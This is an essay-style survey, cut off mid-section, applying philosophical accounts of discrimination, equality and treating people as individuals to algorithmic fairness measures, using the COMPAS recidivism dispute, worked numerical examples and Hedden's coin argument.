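# Philosophical accounts of discrimination, equality and desert applied to algorithmic fairness and debiasing

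## Basic ideas about prediction, fairness measures and debiasing

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether statistical models, and the institutions that act on their predictions, treat people justly. Banks use such models to predict who will repay a loan, employers use them to sort applicants, and courts use them to estimate which defendants will reoffend. Most of the concern is about protected traits, such as race or sex, on the basis of which law or morality restricts differential treatment. Computer scientists have proposed dozens of numerical tests of fairness, along with methods of *debiasing*, which change the training data, the training objective or a model's outputs to reduce a measured unfairness. Unless prediction is perfect, the tests conflict mathematically and no engineering can remove the conflict, so whoever applies them has to choose among them. That choice depends on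 what institutions owe the people they judge, which philosophers have long debated in work on discrimination, equality, desert and justice.

### Score, prediction and decision

Suppose a county court wants to know how likely each new defendant is to reoffend. A developer collects records of past defendants, including details such as age and prior arrests, and whether each went on to reoffend. A learning algorithm finds patterns in these records and produces a rule that turns a new defendant's details into a *score*, here a number between 0 and 1 meant as a probability. The system then makes a *prediction* by flagging everyone whose score is above a threshold as likely to reoffend. Only the last step, in which a judge detains the defendant, sets bail or lets the defendant go, is a *decision*.

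People often confuse a risk score with the threshold applied to it, though a complaint about one need not apply to the other. The score estimates how likely an outcome is, and may be inaccurate. The threshold, above which people are flagged, reflects a judgment about which mistakes are worse. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, shows that a threshold of one half minimizes the total number of errors, and that the best threshold changes if one kind of error is worse than the other. If missing a reoffender is k times as bad as flagging someone who would not reoffend, the least harmful rule flags everyone whose score exceeds 1/(1 + k). *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2017) cites estimates of k for criminal risk tools from 2.6 to more than 15, which would put the threshold between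 0.28 and about 0.06. The right threshold within that range cannot be determined from defendants' records.

The same flag can lead to a longer sentence or a place on a support programme, depending on the decision made with it. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, concludes that a predictive algorithm might be perfectly fair even when someone uses its predictions for nefarious ends. Other philosophers resist such a sharp distinction between prediction and decision, since a tool built for sentencing is hard to assess without considering its use in sentencing. The link between the two also matters in practice, because the standard mathematics assumes that predicting an outcome does not affect it. That assumption fails when, for example, a college sees that a student is likely to drop out and sends a tutor.

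### The COMPAS dispute

A dispute over one tool, COMPAS, shaped much of the field as it is today. In *Machine Bias*, an article for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) argued that this software, used across the United States to predict future crime, was biased against Black people. COMPAS, which the company Northpointe sold to courts, scores defendants using a questionnaire about prior arrests, work, housing and the conduct of friends and family. The questionnaire has no question about race.

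ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with public criminal records. The journalists counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a reoffender, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. An arrest records what the police did and is only a rough proxy for what the defendant did. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated a score of 5 or higher as a flag. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had flagged 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones as low risk.

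Northpointe responded by comparing how often the defendants flagged by the tool went on to reoffend. By ProPublica's own tables, 63% of the flagged Black defendants did, and 59% of the flagged white ones, so a flag indicated roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. In a separate academic rebuttal, Flores and colleagues found that this was also true at each score. ProPublica replied that this was how the test looked to its customers, mainly judges, and that it looked very different to defendants whom the tool had wrongly marked as future criminals.

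Neither side miscalculated badly. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the journalists built their dataset, which put the two-year reoffending rate at 45.1% when a corrected cutoff gives 36.2%. Because of this mistake, the figures Northpointe relied on, 63% and 59%, are probably both too high, but it barely changes the error rates central to the accusation. The two sides were measuring different things, which a made-up example with rounder numbers can illustrate.

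### The measures, in one example

Groups A and B each have 1,000 members, and a model gives everyone a score of either 0.8 or 0.2.

| | A, score 0.8 | A, score 0.2 | B, score 0.8 | B, score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 | 200 | 800 |
| Reoffend | 400 | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| Do not reoffend | 100 | 400 | 40 | 640 |

The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members who actually have the predicted outcome. It is 50% in A (500 people) and 32% in B (320 people). With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags everyone who scores 0.8.

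These scores have *calibration within groups*, which means that in every group, a share x of the people who score x turn out positive (here, reoffend). In both A and B, 80% of those who score 0.8 reoffend, as do 20% of those who score 0.2. (Chouldechova uses a slightly weaker version, which requires the share to match across groups but not to equal the score.) *Classification* points out that ordinary training tends to produce calibration anyway if the model can detect group membership from the data, so requiring it may change very little.

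*Predictive parity*, which was Northpointe's standard, applies the same idea to predictions instead of scores. It requires that the same share of those predicted positive turn out positive in every group. This share, called the positive predictive value, is 80% in both groups.

ProPublica compared error rates. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly predicts to have it. In the example, it is 20% in A (100 out of 500) and 5.9% in B (40 out of 680). The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the model wrongly predicts not to have it. It is 20% in A (100 out of 500) and 50% in B (160 out of 320). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro 2016) introduces *equalized odds*, which requires both rates to be equal across groups, so the example fails on both. The paper also introduces a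 looser criterion, *equal opportunity*, which applies only to people with the desirable outcome. In lending, for instance, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the false positive rate with the wrong denominator, as a share of everyone *predicted* to have the trait. That share is the complement of the positive predictive value. It is 20% in both groups in the example, so on that wording the example would show no disparity in false positives.

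The disparity's effect on people depends on the decision. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the maximum is twelve months longer than the minimum, the policy adds an average of 2.4 months to the sentences of people in A who don't reoffend and 0.7 months to those of their counterparts in B. If flagged people get help with housing instead, the same disparity benefits A.

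Two measures apply the idea of equal error rates to scores. *Balance for the positive class* requires people who have the outcome to receive the same average score in each group, and *balance for the negative class* requires the same for people who do not. The average score for reoffenders is 0.68 in A and 0.50 in B. For people who do not reoffend, it is 0.32 in A and about 0.24 in B.

*Statistical parity* requires that each group receive the positive prediction or decision at the same rate, regardless of actual outcomes. The system here fails this test because it flags 50% of A and 20% of B. Under a related test in American employment law, a selection rate for a protected group below four fifths of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. If going unflagged is the benefit, A's rate is 50% and B's is 80%, so A's rate is only 62.5% of B's and falls below that threshold.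 As Bargh (2026) notes in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, statistical parity has a practical advantage over equalized odds, which needs a trustworthy record of who really had the outcome, and often no such record exists. But an employer can satisfy statistical parity by selecting carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from another, as long as the rates are equal. The carelessly chosen hires then do worse on average, which damages their group's reputation.

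All of these measures compare groups, whereas *individual fairness*, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires that people who are similar with respect to a task receive similar treatment. If the score captures everything relevant in the example, a single threshold for everyone satisfies individual fairness, whatever the group totals are. Applying this standard requires deciding who is similar to whom. *Relative notions of fairness*, a later chapter of the same textbook, observes that similarity is usually judged by merit, and that much then depends on what the decision is for. It also describes a rival view that some present differences between people result from past injustice or misfortune and should be discounted.

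The list could go on. Hedden counts eleven statistical criteria in the literature, most of them variations on the ones above.

### Why the measures conflict

The rule in the example applies the same way to people with the same score, whatever their group, yet it satisfies one family of measures and fails the others. One flag in five is a mistake in both groups, but these mistakes affect different shares of the people who would not have reoffended. In A, the system flags 500 people, 100 of them mistakenly, out of 500 who would not have reoffended. In B, it flags only 200, 40 of them mistakenly, out of 680 who would not have reoffended. False negatives, by contrast, are proportionally more common in B, because so many of its members score 0.2 that the minority of them who reoffend make up half of all B's reoffenders.

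Chouldechova put this into one equation. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. Then in any group

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, and for B 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5.9%. Suppose a better model lowers B's false negative rate to A's 20% while PPV stays at 80% in both groups. B's false positive rate is then 9.4%, still less than half of A's. It follows from the equation that if base rates differ, a predictor with predictive parity cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. One exception is a predictor that makes no false positives, since PPV is then 1 and the base rate drops out. A tool that flagged only people certain to reoffend, and missed the same share of reoffenders in each group, would therefore meet all three conditions. The other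 exception is the absurd case of a predictor whose every flag is wrong.

In Chouldechova's analysis of the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so COMPAS had to have some imbalance in its error rates at any threshold where it had predictive parity. This makes the unequal error rates weaker evidence of a defect in the software. It does not show that the imbalance was harmless, and Chouldechova, who calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, does not claim that it does.

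A companion result concerns scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that if a method of assigning scores has calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class, then either the two groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction. The core of the reasoning is short. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who reoffend. Let reoffenders average x and everyone else y, with the same x and y in both groups, as balance demands. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

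p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Then x = 1 and y = 0, and the fraction is undefined. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions but don't guarantee it. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give everyone the shared base rate as their score, which is fair by these measures but doesn't help a judge tell who is more likely to reoffend.

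Requiring the three conditions to hold only approximately does not help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that this is possible only when base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) goes further and shows how the sizes of the violations constrain one another. This form of the result seems more useful, since a gap of twenty percentage points in error rates is much more serious than a gap of two.

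Statistical parity also conflicts with the other measures. To flag half of B as well as half of A, the system would have to flag 300 of the 800 people in B who score 0.2. If it chose them at random, 60 of them would reoffend. The positive predictive value in B would fall from 80% to 44%, and its false positive rate would rise to 41%, twice that of A. In general, according to *Classification*, statistical parity conflicts with calibration whenever base rates differ. It also conflicts with equalized odds if, in addition, the outcome has just two values and the prediction carries some information about it. Even a perfect predictor would violate statistical parity here, because it would flag 50% of A and 32% of B. Bargh recommends checking the base rates before enforcing statistical parity, which seems a minimal precaution.

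Each of these theorems sets requirements on a single object, either a score or a yes-or-no prediction. *Classification* notes that the proof for predictions does not cover the case where a score is calibrated and the predictions made from it have equal error rates. A court could therefore keep calibrated scores and equalize the error rates by using different thresholds for different groups. The predictions would then be where the conflict appears, because a flag would no longer mean the same thing in each group.

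### Three points at which to debias

Deleting the protected trait from the data, often a developer's first idea, does little to change the fairness measures, because many neutral features in a large dataset each carry a trace of the trait and together can reveal it. In the textbook's example, a visit to one website is only weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history with hundreds of visits reveals it. Neutral features that stand in for a protected trait are called *proxies*. Methods that do change the measures intervene before, during or after training.

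One way to debias a model is to alter the data before training. A method by Zemel and colleagues, which Hardt and colleagues describe, re-encodes each person's record to make it statistically independent of the protected trait while keeping as much other information as possible. Any model trained on the new records then satisfies statistical parity. But *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that when base rates differ, removing group information both overall and within each outcome class removes everything that helps to predict the outcome. The usual fairness measures can also miss disparities that remain after the data are altered. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalize the base rates. The usual measures then showed parity, but a check against audit-study data still found a disparity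 of about 10%.

During training, a developer can change what the algorithm minimizes by adding a penalty that grows with the gap between the groups' flagging rates. Because the algorithm then balances accuracy against the gap as it learns, this method can preserve more accuracy than the alternatives. But it requires access to the raw data and the training process, which a court that buys a finished product does not have.

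Developers can also leave a trained model unchanged and adjust how its scores become predictions. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this for equalized odds using only the score and the person's group. Each threshold gives a group a pair of false positive and true positive rates, and choosing randomly between two thresholds, with weighted probabilities, gives the pairs in between. The method finds the pairs that every group can reach and picks the one with the lowest expected loss. The groups usually end up with different thresholds, and some people's predictions depend on the random choice. In the example, the system would clear some members of A who score 0.8 while flagging some members of B who score 0.2. The method works on any model, even a secret one. The standard objection is that it explicitly uses race or sex to set the thresholds.

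None of these techniques provides a reason for choosing its target. The measures also don't show why a disparity exists. A spiteful official and an unequal society can produce the same difference in acceptance rates, and Hardt and colleagues proved that no test that uses only predictions, outcomes and group membership can always distinguish situations that call for different verdicts. The maxim that like cases deserve like treatment does not settle the matter either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, both sides in the COMPAS dispute could appeal to it, one by comparing people with the same score and the other by comparing people with the same later conduct.

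Binns (2018) concludes in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that "fairness", as computer scientists use it, is best understood as "a placeholder term for a variety of normative egalitarian considerations". Some of these concern equal chances of a benefit, others the harm done to the worst off, and others the relevance of past injustice. If Binns is right, two people who agree that a risk tool must be fair may mean quite different things by it. They would need to say which considerations they have in mind, and why those apply to bail or to loans, before they could tell which measures to check.

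## What makes discrimination wrong, and whether an algorithm can discriminate

Philosophers usually start from a morally neutral definition of discrimination, though in ordinary speech calling a model discriminatory accuses someone of wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives a standard definition, on which to discriminate against people is to disadvantage them because of some trait they have. Philosophers disagree about why this is wrong when it is. Some locate the wrong in the discriminator's mind, others in the public meaning of the act or in its effects. The choice matters for software because software has effects but is usually assumed to have no mind.

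Suppose a company trains a model on its managers' past ratings of employees and uses the scores to shortlist job applicants. Of the 1,000 men and 1,000 women who apply, 400 of each would do the job well. But the managers tended to underrate women, and the model has learned to reproduce their ratings. It recommends 400 men and 300 women, all of them capable, and passes over 100 equally capable women. The data don't include applicants' sex, but the model lowers the scores of people with gaps in their employment, and more women than men have such gaps.

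### The discriminator's state of mind

According to the most familiar explanation, discrimination is wrong because the decision-maker has a systematic animosity towards some social group, or a preference for or against it. Binns attributes mental-state views of this kind to Richard Arneson, Thomas Scanlon and Annabelle Lever, though Arneson has also defended an account based on harm.

The best argument for this view is a case in which the discriminator's reason is the only thing to object to. An employer fires a woman because he dislikes women. He blames her performance, and nobody ever learns the truth. She soon finds a better-paid job, and the position of women in general is unaffected. Many people still think he wronged her. Employers have wide discretion over whom to dismiss, so his reason seems to have made an otherwise permissible dismissal impermissible. Scanlon holds that a person's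 reasons do not usually determine whether an act is permissible. Someone who saves a drowning stranger in hope of a reward acts permissibly, and the motive affects only how much praise the rescuer deserves. But Scanlon treats discrimination as an exception. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander, who had once traced the wrong to a false belief in some people's inferior worth, later rejected that exception. If Alexander is right, the employer has a bad character but did nothing impermissible.

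A hiring model has no feelings towards applicants. Binns concludes that if discrimination requires contempt or animosity, algorithmic systems cannot discriminate as such. They could still be unjust in some other way.

Binns considers two replies. The first is that the people who build the system may have embedded a bias on purpose or negligently overlooked a disparity. The second concerns the human judgments used as training labels. Philosophers such as Philip Pettit argue that a suitably organised group can be responsible for a judgment that combines many individual ones. If the managers' ratings expressed prejudice, perhaps a model that combines those ratings deserves the same criticism. Binns regards both as special cases and thinks mental-state accounts do not transfer naturally to algorithms.

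In hiring, these cases are probably less unusual than that suggests, because performance ratings and past hiring decisions are human judgments. But one weakness of the argument from labels is that the managers never considered these applicants, nor did they organise themselves to reach a joint verdict on anyone. Their prejudice explains the low scores, but the decision can be made without any prejudiced person taking part. The appeal to negligence is more convincing, since the company could have checked the ratings against other evidence. But a negligent company may bear women no ill will, so this reply requires a broader idea of what a bad state of mind is.

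In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Eidelson argues that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it manifests a failure to respect people as equals. Respecting people as equals means trying to find out what their interests are and giving those interests the same weight as anyone else's. Someone can fail to do this without hatred or false beliefs about people's worth. Suppose that animals have the same moral status as humans, and that two scientists perform the same painful experiments on them. One sincerely believes that animals matter less, and the other knows that they do not. The scientist with the false belief hardly seems more disrespectful. Both discount the animals' interests, which Eidelson takes to be the basic fault, and the one who knows better also shows contempt.

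Software does not deliberate about anyone's interests, but a company does when it buys a model, tests it and decides to keep using it. If managers did nothing when the model passed over 100 capable women, but would have investigated at once had the candidates been men, they gave women's interests less weight. If they made every reasonable check and still missed the problem, they did not give women's interests less weight. The same scores could therefore be wrongful discrimination at one company and a misfortune at another. This is plausible as a judgment of the two companies, but harder to accept as a complete description of what happened to the women, who lost the same jobs in both cases.

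### Meaning, harm and standing

Three other accounts do not depend on anyone's private thoughts. Deborah Hellman argued in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that discrimination is wrong when it demeans. Moreau's *Discrimination and Subordination* explains that, on this view, an act demeans people if it sends the message that they are less worthy than others and thereby lowers their status. Demeaning someone usually takes power, so an employee who spits at her boss insults him without demeaning him. History matters too, because it gives some distinctions a meaning that others lack. Firing people for the number of syllables in their surname is bizarre, but it does not recall a long practice of treating people with such names as inferior.

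Hellman's account applies readily to a hiring model that explicitly penalizes applicants for being female. An employer has power over applicants, and the penalty would be demeaning whatever its programmer intended. A penalty for employment gaps is harder to judge because it has no such obvious public meaning and applicants may never learn of it. Eidelson also doubts that social meaning matters in its own right. A tourist who innocently utters a foreign slur and hurts nobody does not seem to have done wrong. If the slur hurts someone, or the tourist should have known better, the harm or the carelessness explains the wrong.

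In the best-known account based on harm, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off, and that the harm counts for more when they are already undeservedly badly off. This explains why discrimination against disadvantaged groups usually seems worse, and it applies to software without adjustment. The standard objection is that a secret sexist seems to act wrongly even if his victim ends up better off. Defenders can reply that he shows bad character but does not act wrongly, or they can follow Arneson and appeal to rules. Since people judge their own cases badly, a rule against all discrimination, including harmless instances, may prevent more harm than case-by-case judgment. Critics also object that one person's contribution to the disadvantage of a whole group is too small to matter, but this is less persuasive against a model that screens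 every applicant to a large employer.

However, harm is always relative to some alternative, and a different hiring model might reject just as many capable people. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, considers a university with 100 places that ranks its applicants by algorithm. Retraining the algorithm can change who is rejected but not how many. In the hiring case, 800 applicants are capable. If the company has 700 places, 100 capable people will miss out whatever it does, and the model's only effect is that all 100 are women. Thomsen's solution is to consider vulnerability, since the same rejection can harm some people and groups more than others. Whether the model causes additional harm then depends on facts outside it, such as how easily the rejected women can find other work.

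Sophia Moreau's account captures the objection in the case of the 100 women more directly. Moreau argues that discrimination wrongs people by failing to treat them as equals. One way it can do this is through subordination, in which a social group has less power and authority than others across society and attracts more censure. She emphasises *structural accommodations*, arrangements that quietly suit a dominant group and make everyone else's needs look exceptional. A restaurant that stocks only tight, buttoned uniforms forces an employee with a muscular disability to ask for a special one. A penalty for employment gaps plausibly works in the same way, because it treats a career without caring duties as the norm.

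Discrimination can also take away what Moreau, in *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, calls *deliberative freedom*: the freedom to decide how to live without having to treat a trait such as one's sex, or other people's assumptions about it, as a burden. People do not have a right to this freedom in every case. Everyone who wants to play professional hockey in Canada can fairly be asked to bear years of training and fierce competition, but a woman whom the league bars because of her sex faces a burden that comes from other people's ideas about women. In the hiring case, the company could argue that an employment gap reflects the applicant's own choice, but this defence is weak because the size of the penalty comes from the managers' assumptions. The fact that applicants don't know about the model doesn't help the company either, since deliberative freedom includes actually having the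 options one deliberates about.

The remaining wrong on Moreau's list is denying people a basic good, one they need to be, and be seen as, full participants in society. Some critics reply that every wrong on the list reduces to subordination. They argue, for example, that having one's sex constantly in mind is a serious burden mainly because women face disadvantage in so many other places.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

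Law in many countries distinguishes *direct discrimination*, which treats people worse because of a protected trait, from *indirect discrimination*, which disadvantages a group through a neutral rule without adequate justification. The corresponding American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. An employer who refuses to hire women discriminates directly, while one who refuses to hire anyone below average height excludes far more women than men and discriminates indirectly if the rule lacks adequate justification.

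It is tempting to say that direct discrimination is intentional and indirect discrimination is not. Thomsen, in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, rejects this by comparing four hiring models:

| | Sex is a feature | Only features that stand in for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Employer wants to avoid hiring women | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| Employer has no such aim | Model 3 | Model 4 |

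If intention determined whether a model discriminates directly or indirectly, models 1 and 2 would discriminate directly and models 3 and 4 indirectly. Thomsen thinks that the features determine this, so models 1 and 3 discriminate directly and models 2 and 4 indirectly. The employer directly discriminates by choosing to build model 2, but that choice does not determine how the model discriminates. An employer can also intend to discriminate but adopt a policy that does not. For example, a misogynist employer might favour applicants from certain schools and with certain hobbies because he believes this will keep women out, but his information is out of date and the policy does not disadvantage women at all.

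Others draw the line between direct and indirect discrimination differently. The philosopher Andrew Altman counts the literacy tests that kept Black Americans from voting as direct discrimination, because the people who wrote them were targeting race. Moreau's definition of direct discrimination includes policies that single people out by a trait very closely connected to a protected one, so a close enough proxy could make model 4 directly discriminatory. Thomsen's test has the practical advantage that an auditor can apply it by inspecting the model, without establishing what anyone intended. By that test, the company's model indirectly discriminates against women, and adding a field for sex would make the discrimination direct, even if the developer meant no harm.

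Whether discrimination is direct or indirect matters legally. Under the European Union directive that Thomsen cites, a neutral rule with an unequal effect is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A warehouse might therefore require a forklift certificate even if few women hold one. Direct discrimination generally has no such defence, which suggests that lawmakers consider it worse. Thomsen doubts that it is. One model might multiply a feature by 100 and add 2 points for sex, while another multiplies the same feature by 100 and adds 5,000 times a feature correlated with sex, where both features run from 0 to 1. The first model uses sex directly, but sex barely affects its scores, whereas the correlated feature nearly determines the second model's scores. The comparison works only because the models predict different outcomes. Thomsen concedes that if both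 predicted the same outcome and were designed for accuracy, the correlated feature would not get more weight than sex itself.

Thomsen questions whether a prediction can disadvantage anyone by itself, much as Hedden separates an algorithm's fairness from how people use it. A diagnostic model that detects a disease more accurately by using sex and ethnicity does distinguish between groups, but everyone benefits if doctors treat the patients it identifies. The company cannot claim that everyone benefits from its model, because the scores are wrong about 100 women.

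Philosophers also disagree about whether indirect discrimination is really discrimination. Eidelson thinks it is not, because if unequal effects were enough, a state that failed to increase funding for middle schools would be discriminating against the groups that depend on them most. Eidelson still accepts laws against rules with unequal effects, as a way of reducing inequality. Moreau replies that people who unknowingly impose an unjustified disadvantage are negligent, and that this negligence is a failure to take others' interests seriously. Cossette-Lefebvre, in *When Do Unequal Results Amount to Wrongful Indirect Discrimination?*, similarly combines structural disadvantage with wrongful negligence. Hellman instead argues that indirect discrimination is wrong because it compounds an earlier injustice.

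### Treating people as individuals

Suppose the company does record sex, and that in its data women leave within two years more often than men. A female applicant who intends to stay for twenty years gets a lower score because of what other women did. This is *statistical discrimination*, treating people according to what is typical of a group they belong to. She would naturally complain that the company has not treated her as an individual, and defendants make the same complaint about risk scores in sentencing.

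If that complaint is sound, it condemns every predictive model, since a deterministic model gives the same score to any two people with the same recorded attributes. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that it would condemn much more, because no decision is free of generalization. Binns illustrates Schauer's point with an employer who rejects smokers because they are less productive on average. If the employer replaces this rule with an aptitude test, the decision looks more individual. But inferring job performance from a test score is also a generalization, and some people who do badly on the test would have worked well. A rejected applicant can still complain that the company relied on a crude generalization when a better one was available at reasonable cost.

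Lippert-Rasmussen's reading of the ideal allows for Schauer's point. On his definition, quoted in Munch and Knudsen's *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, treating someone as an individual means acting on "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available". Munch and Knudsen give the example of a head of admissions who rejects an application because the applicant's name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate, when the rest of the CV would have been better evidence. By this standard, a model that uses hundreds of details may treat applicants as individuals better than an interviewer acting on a hunch does. The definition also creates a problem for debiasing. If sex helps predict who will stay in the job, a company that deletes it from the data ignores relevant information and so treats applicants less as individuals.

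Eidelson objects that this turns a particular way of wronging a person into a general duty to handle evidence carefully. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), he describes the requirement instead as a form of respect for autonomy. It permits generalization but forbids treating a group's record as decisive when it is up to the person how to act. The company may consider how long women tend to stay, provided it also gives proper weight to what this applicant has done with her own life, including how long she kept her previous jobs. A score that depends mostly on sex fails this test even if accurate on average.

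Munch and Knudsen reply that wrongful imprisonment also disregards people's autonomy, but the obvious complaint about it isn't that it fails to treat them as individuals. They propose that treating people as individuals means attending to their agency, including their beliefs, desires and intentions. This would also rule out a score that rests on sex alone. But none of these readings fully explains what was wrong with the original model. It used personal work histories, and an employment gap may well reflect a person's own decision. The problem was that the managers had undervalued women, and collecting more detail about each applicant would not necessarily have corrected that.

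### One wrong or several

The variety of cases has led many philosophers to doubt that all wrongful discrimination has something in common. Munch and Steglich-Petersen (2025), in *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination*, propose that the shared flaw is bias. Bias is a more general flaw than causing harm or showing disrespect, so their account leaves room for both to matter. They draw on recent work by Thomas Kelly, who understands bias roughly as a systematic departure from a norm. Coins and samples can be biased in this sense without having intentions, so a model can be too.

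The hiring model is clearly biased if the norm is to recommend capable people, because all its mistakes fall on women. Suppose instead that it predicted performance accurately but still scored women lower on average, because an unequal education system had left fewer of them qualified. It would then be unbiased by the norm of accuracy, but might be badly biased by a norm against entrenching inequality. Calling discrimination a bias thus helps to explain how a mindless system can discriminate, but one still has to say which norms apply to hiring, and the older accounts disagree about that. The source of a bias also matters in practice. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), which examines whether algorithms themselves can be biased or only their data, points out that people need to identify the causes of discrimination to prevent it and make amends.

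Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) is more pessimistic about finding a single wrong. *Wrongful Discrimination* compares accounts based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations, and finds that each explains some standard cases of direct discrimination but does less well with indirect discrimination, implicit bias and algorithms. Lippert-Rasmussen is the leading defender of the harm account, yet calls the prospects of any single-factor account bleak. For a system without intentions, this means that ruling out one kind of wrong, for instance by showing that nobody meant to exclude women, leaves open whether the system discriminates wrongfully in another way.

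### Which fairness measures the accounts support

The model recommends 40% of the men and 30% of the women, so it fails statistical parity. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is also below the four-fifths threshold in American employment law. The model's recommendations match the managers' ratings for both sexes, so measured against those ratings it satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity. Measured against applicants' real ability, it still satisfies predictive parity, since everyone it recommends is capable, but its false negative rate is 25% for women and zero for men. An auditor who had only the ratings would miss these false negatives, which are the most important error.

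Thomsen argues that none of the usual measures identifies what is wrong with indirect discrimination. Suppose that 50% of tumours in one group of patients are malignant, and 20% in another. A perfect diagnostic system would violate statistical parity, and a hospital could restore parity only by misdiagnosing people. Or suppose that a system is right about 99% of the majority and 95% of a minority, and cannot do better for the minority. Equal accuracy would then require more mistakes about the majority. Both changes would be *levelling down*, which means making some people worse off and nobody better off in order to achieve equality, and Thomsen sees no reason at all to do it. The examples are convincing about medicine, where any mistake is bad for the patient. In hiring, a high score is good for the applicant and a low score is bad, whether or not the score is accurate. A defender of parity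 could therefore say that it matters in distributing jobs though not in diagnosing tumours. Thomsen's own view allows something close to this, since a disparity can be good evidence of harm.

On the harm account, then, the measures are evidence of harm. Equal opportunity, the requirement that capable men and women have the same chance of selection, is the most useful for the hiring model because it focuses on the harmful errors, which are rejections of capable applicants. It would still need adjusting for how much each rejection harms the applicant.

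Mental-state accounts do not support any measure, because prejudiced and innocent companies can produce identical figures. Eidelson's account gives the company a reason to look for disparities but does not set a target for them. It may favour scores calibrated within groups and a single threshold, since a company that cares equally about wrongly rejecting a man and a woman would ordinarily demand the same probability of success from both. Hellman's account mainly concerns a model's inputs and their public meaning, which none of the measures captures. The demand to treat people as individuals, as Lippert-Rasmussen reads it, favours accuracy and perhaps individual fairness. Eidelson's reading requires attention to a person's choices, which error rates do not show. If the wrong is bias, the right measure is the one that matches the norm the model ought to meet.

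Moreau's concern with subordination comes closest to supporting statistical parity, because a group's share of good jobs affects its standing in society. Legal scholars call this concern *anti-subordination* and distinguish it from *anti-classification*, which opposes sorting people by protected traits. According to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), machine learning research has concentrated on anti-classification and neglected anti-subordination. But equal rates could not be enough even for Moreau, because a company that reached them by choosing women carelessly might reinforce the assumptions that made the managers underrate women.

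## Equal meaning of scores or equal rates of error

Accounts of wrongful discrimination do not settle the COMPAS dispute, because both sides could claim to treat like cases alike. On one reading, defendants are alike if they have the same score, which is all an official can know about their future. A score should then mean the same thing in every group, which is the idea behind calibration. On the other reading, defendants are alike if they would behave the same way. People who would not reoffend should then be equally likely to be flagged whatever their group, as equalized odds requires.

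Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, describes an airline passenger who knows he is not carrying a bomb. For him, the risk of a wrongful stop is the rate at which the screening system stops harmless people. The security staff do not know he is harmless, so they multiply that rate by the share of passengers who are harmless and get a lower figure. Both reason correctly from what they know. Hinsch doubts that officials must always adopt the passenger's point of view, since that would forbid them to act on their own evidence whenever someone else had better evidence.

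When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect predictor can give scores the same meaning for each group and also have equal error rates, so several philosophers have argued that one of these is not a requirement of fairness.

### The coin argument

If a perfectly fair procedure can violate a condition, that condition is not necessary for fairness. Hedden therefore constructs a procedure that nobody could reasonably call unfair. Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes at random into room A or room B. An algorithm must predict who is a "heads person", someone whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores which room people are in, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

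Suppose each room has 20 people, and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

| | Room A, label 0.75 | Room A, label 0.125 | Room B, label 0.6 | Room B, label 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Heads | 9 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Tails | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The algorithm predicts heads for the people with the higher label in each room, 12 in room A and 10 in room B. The measures are then as follows.

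| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Heads predictions that are right | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
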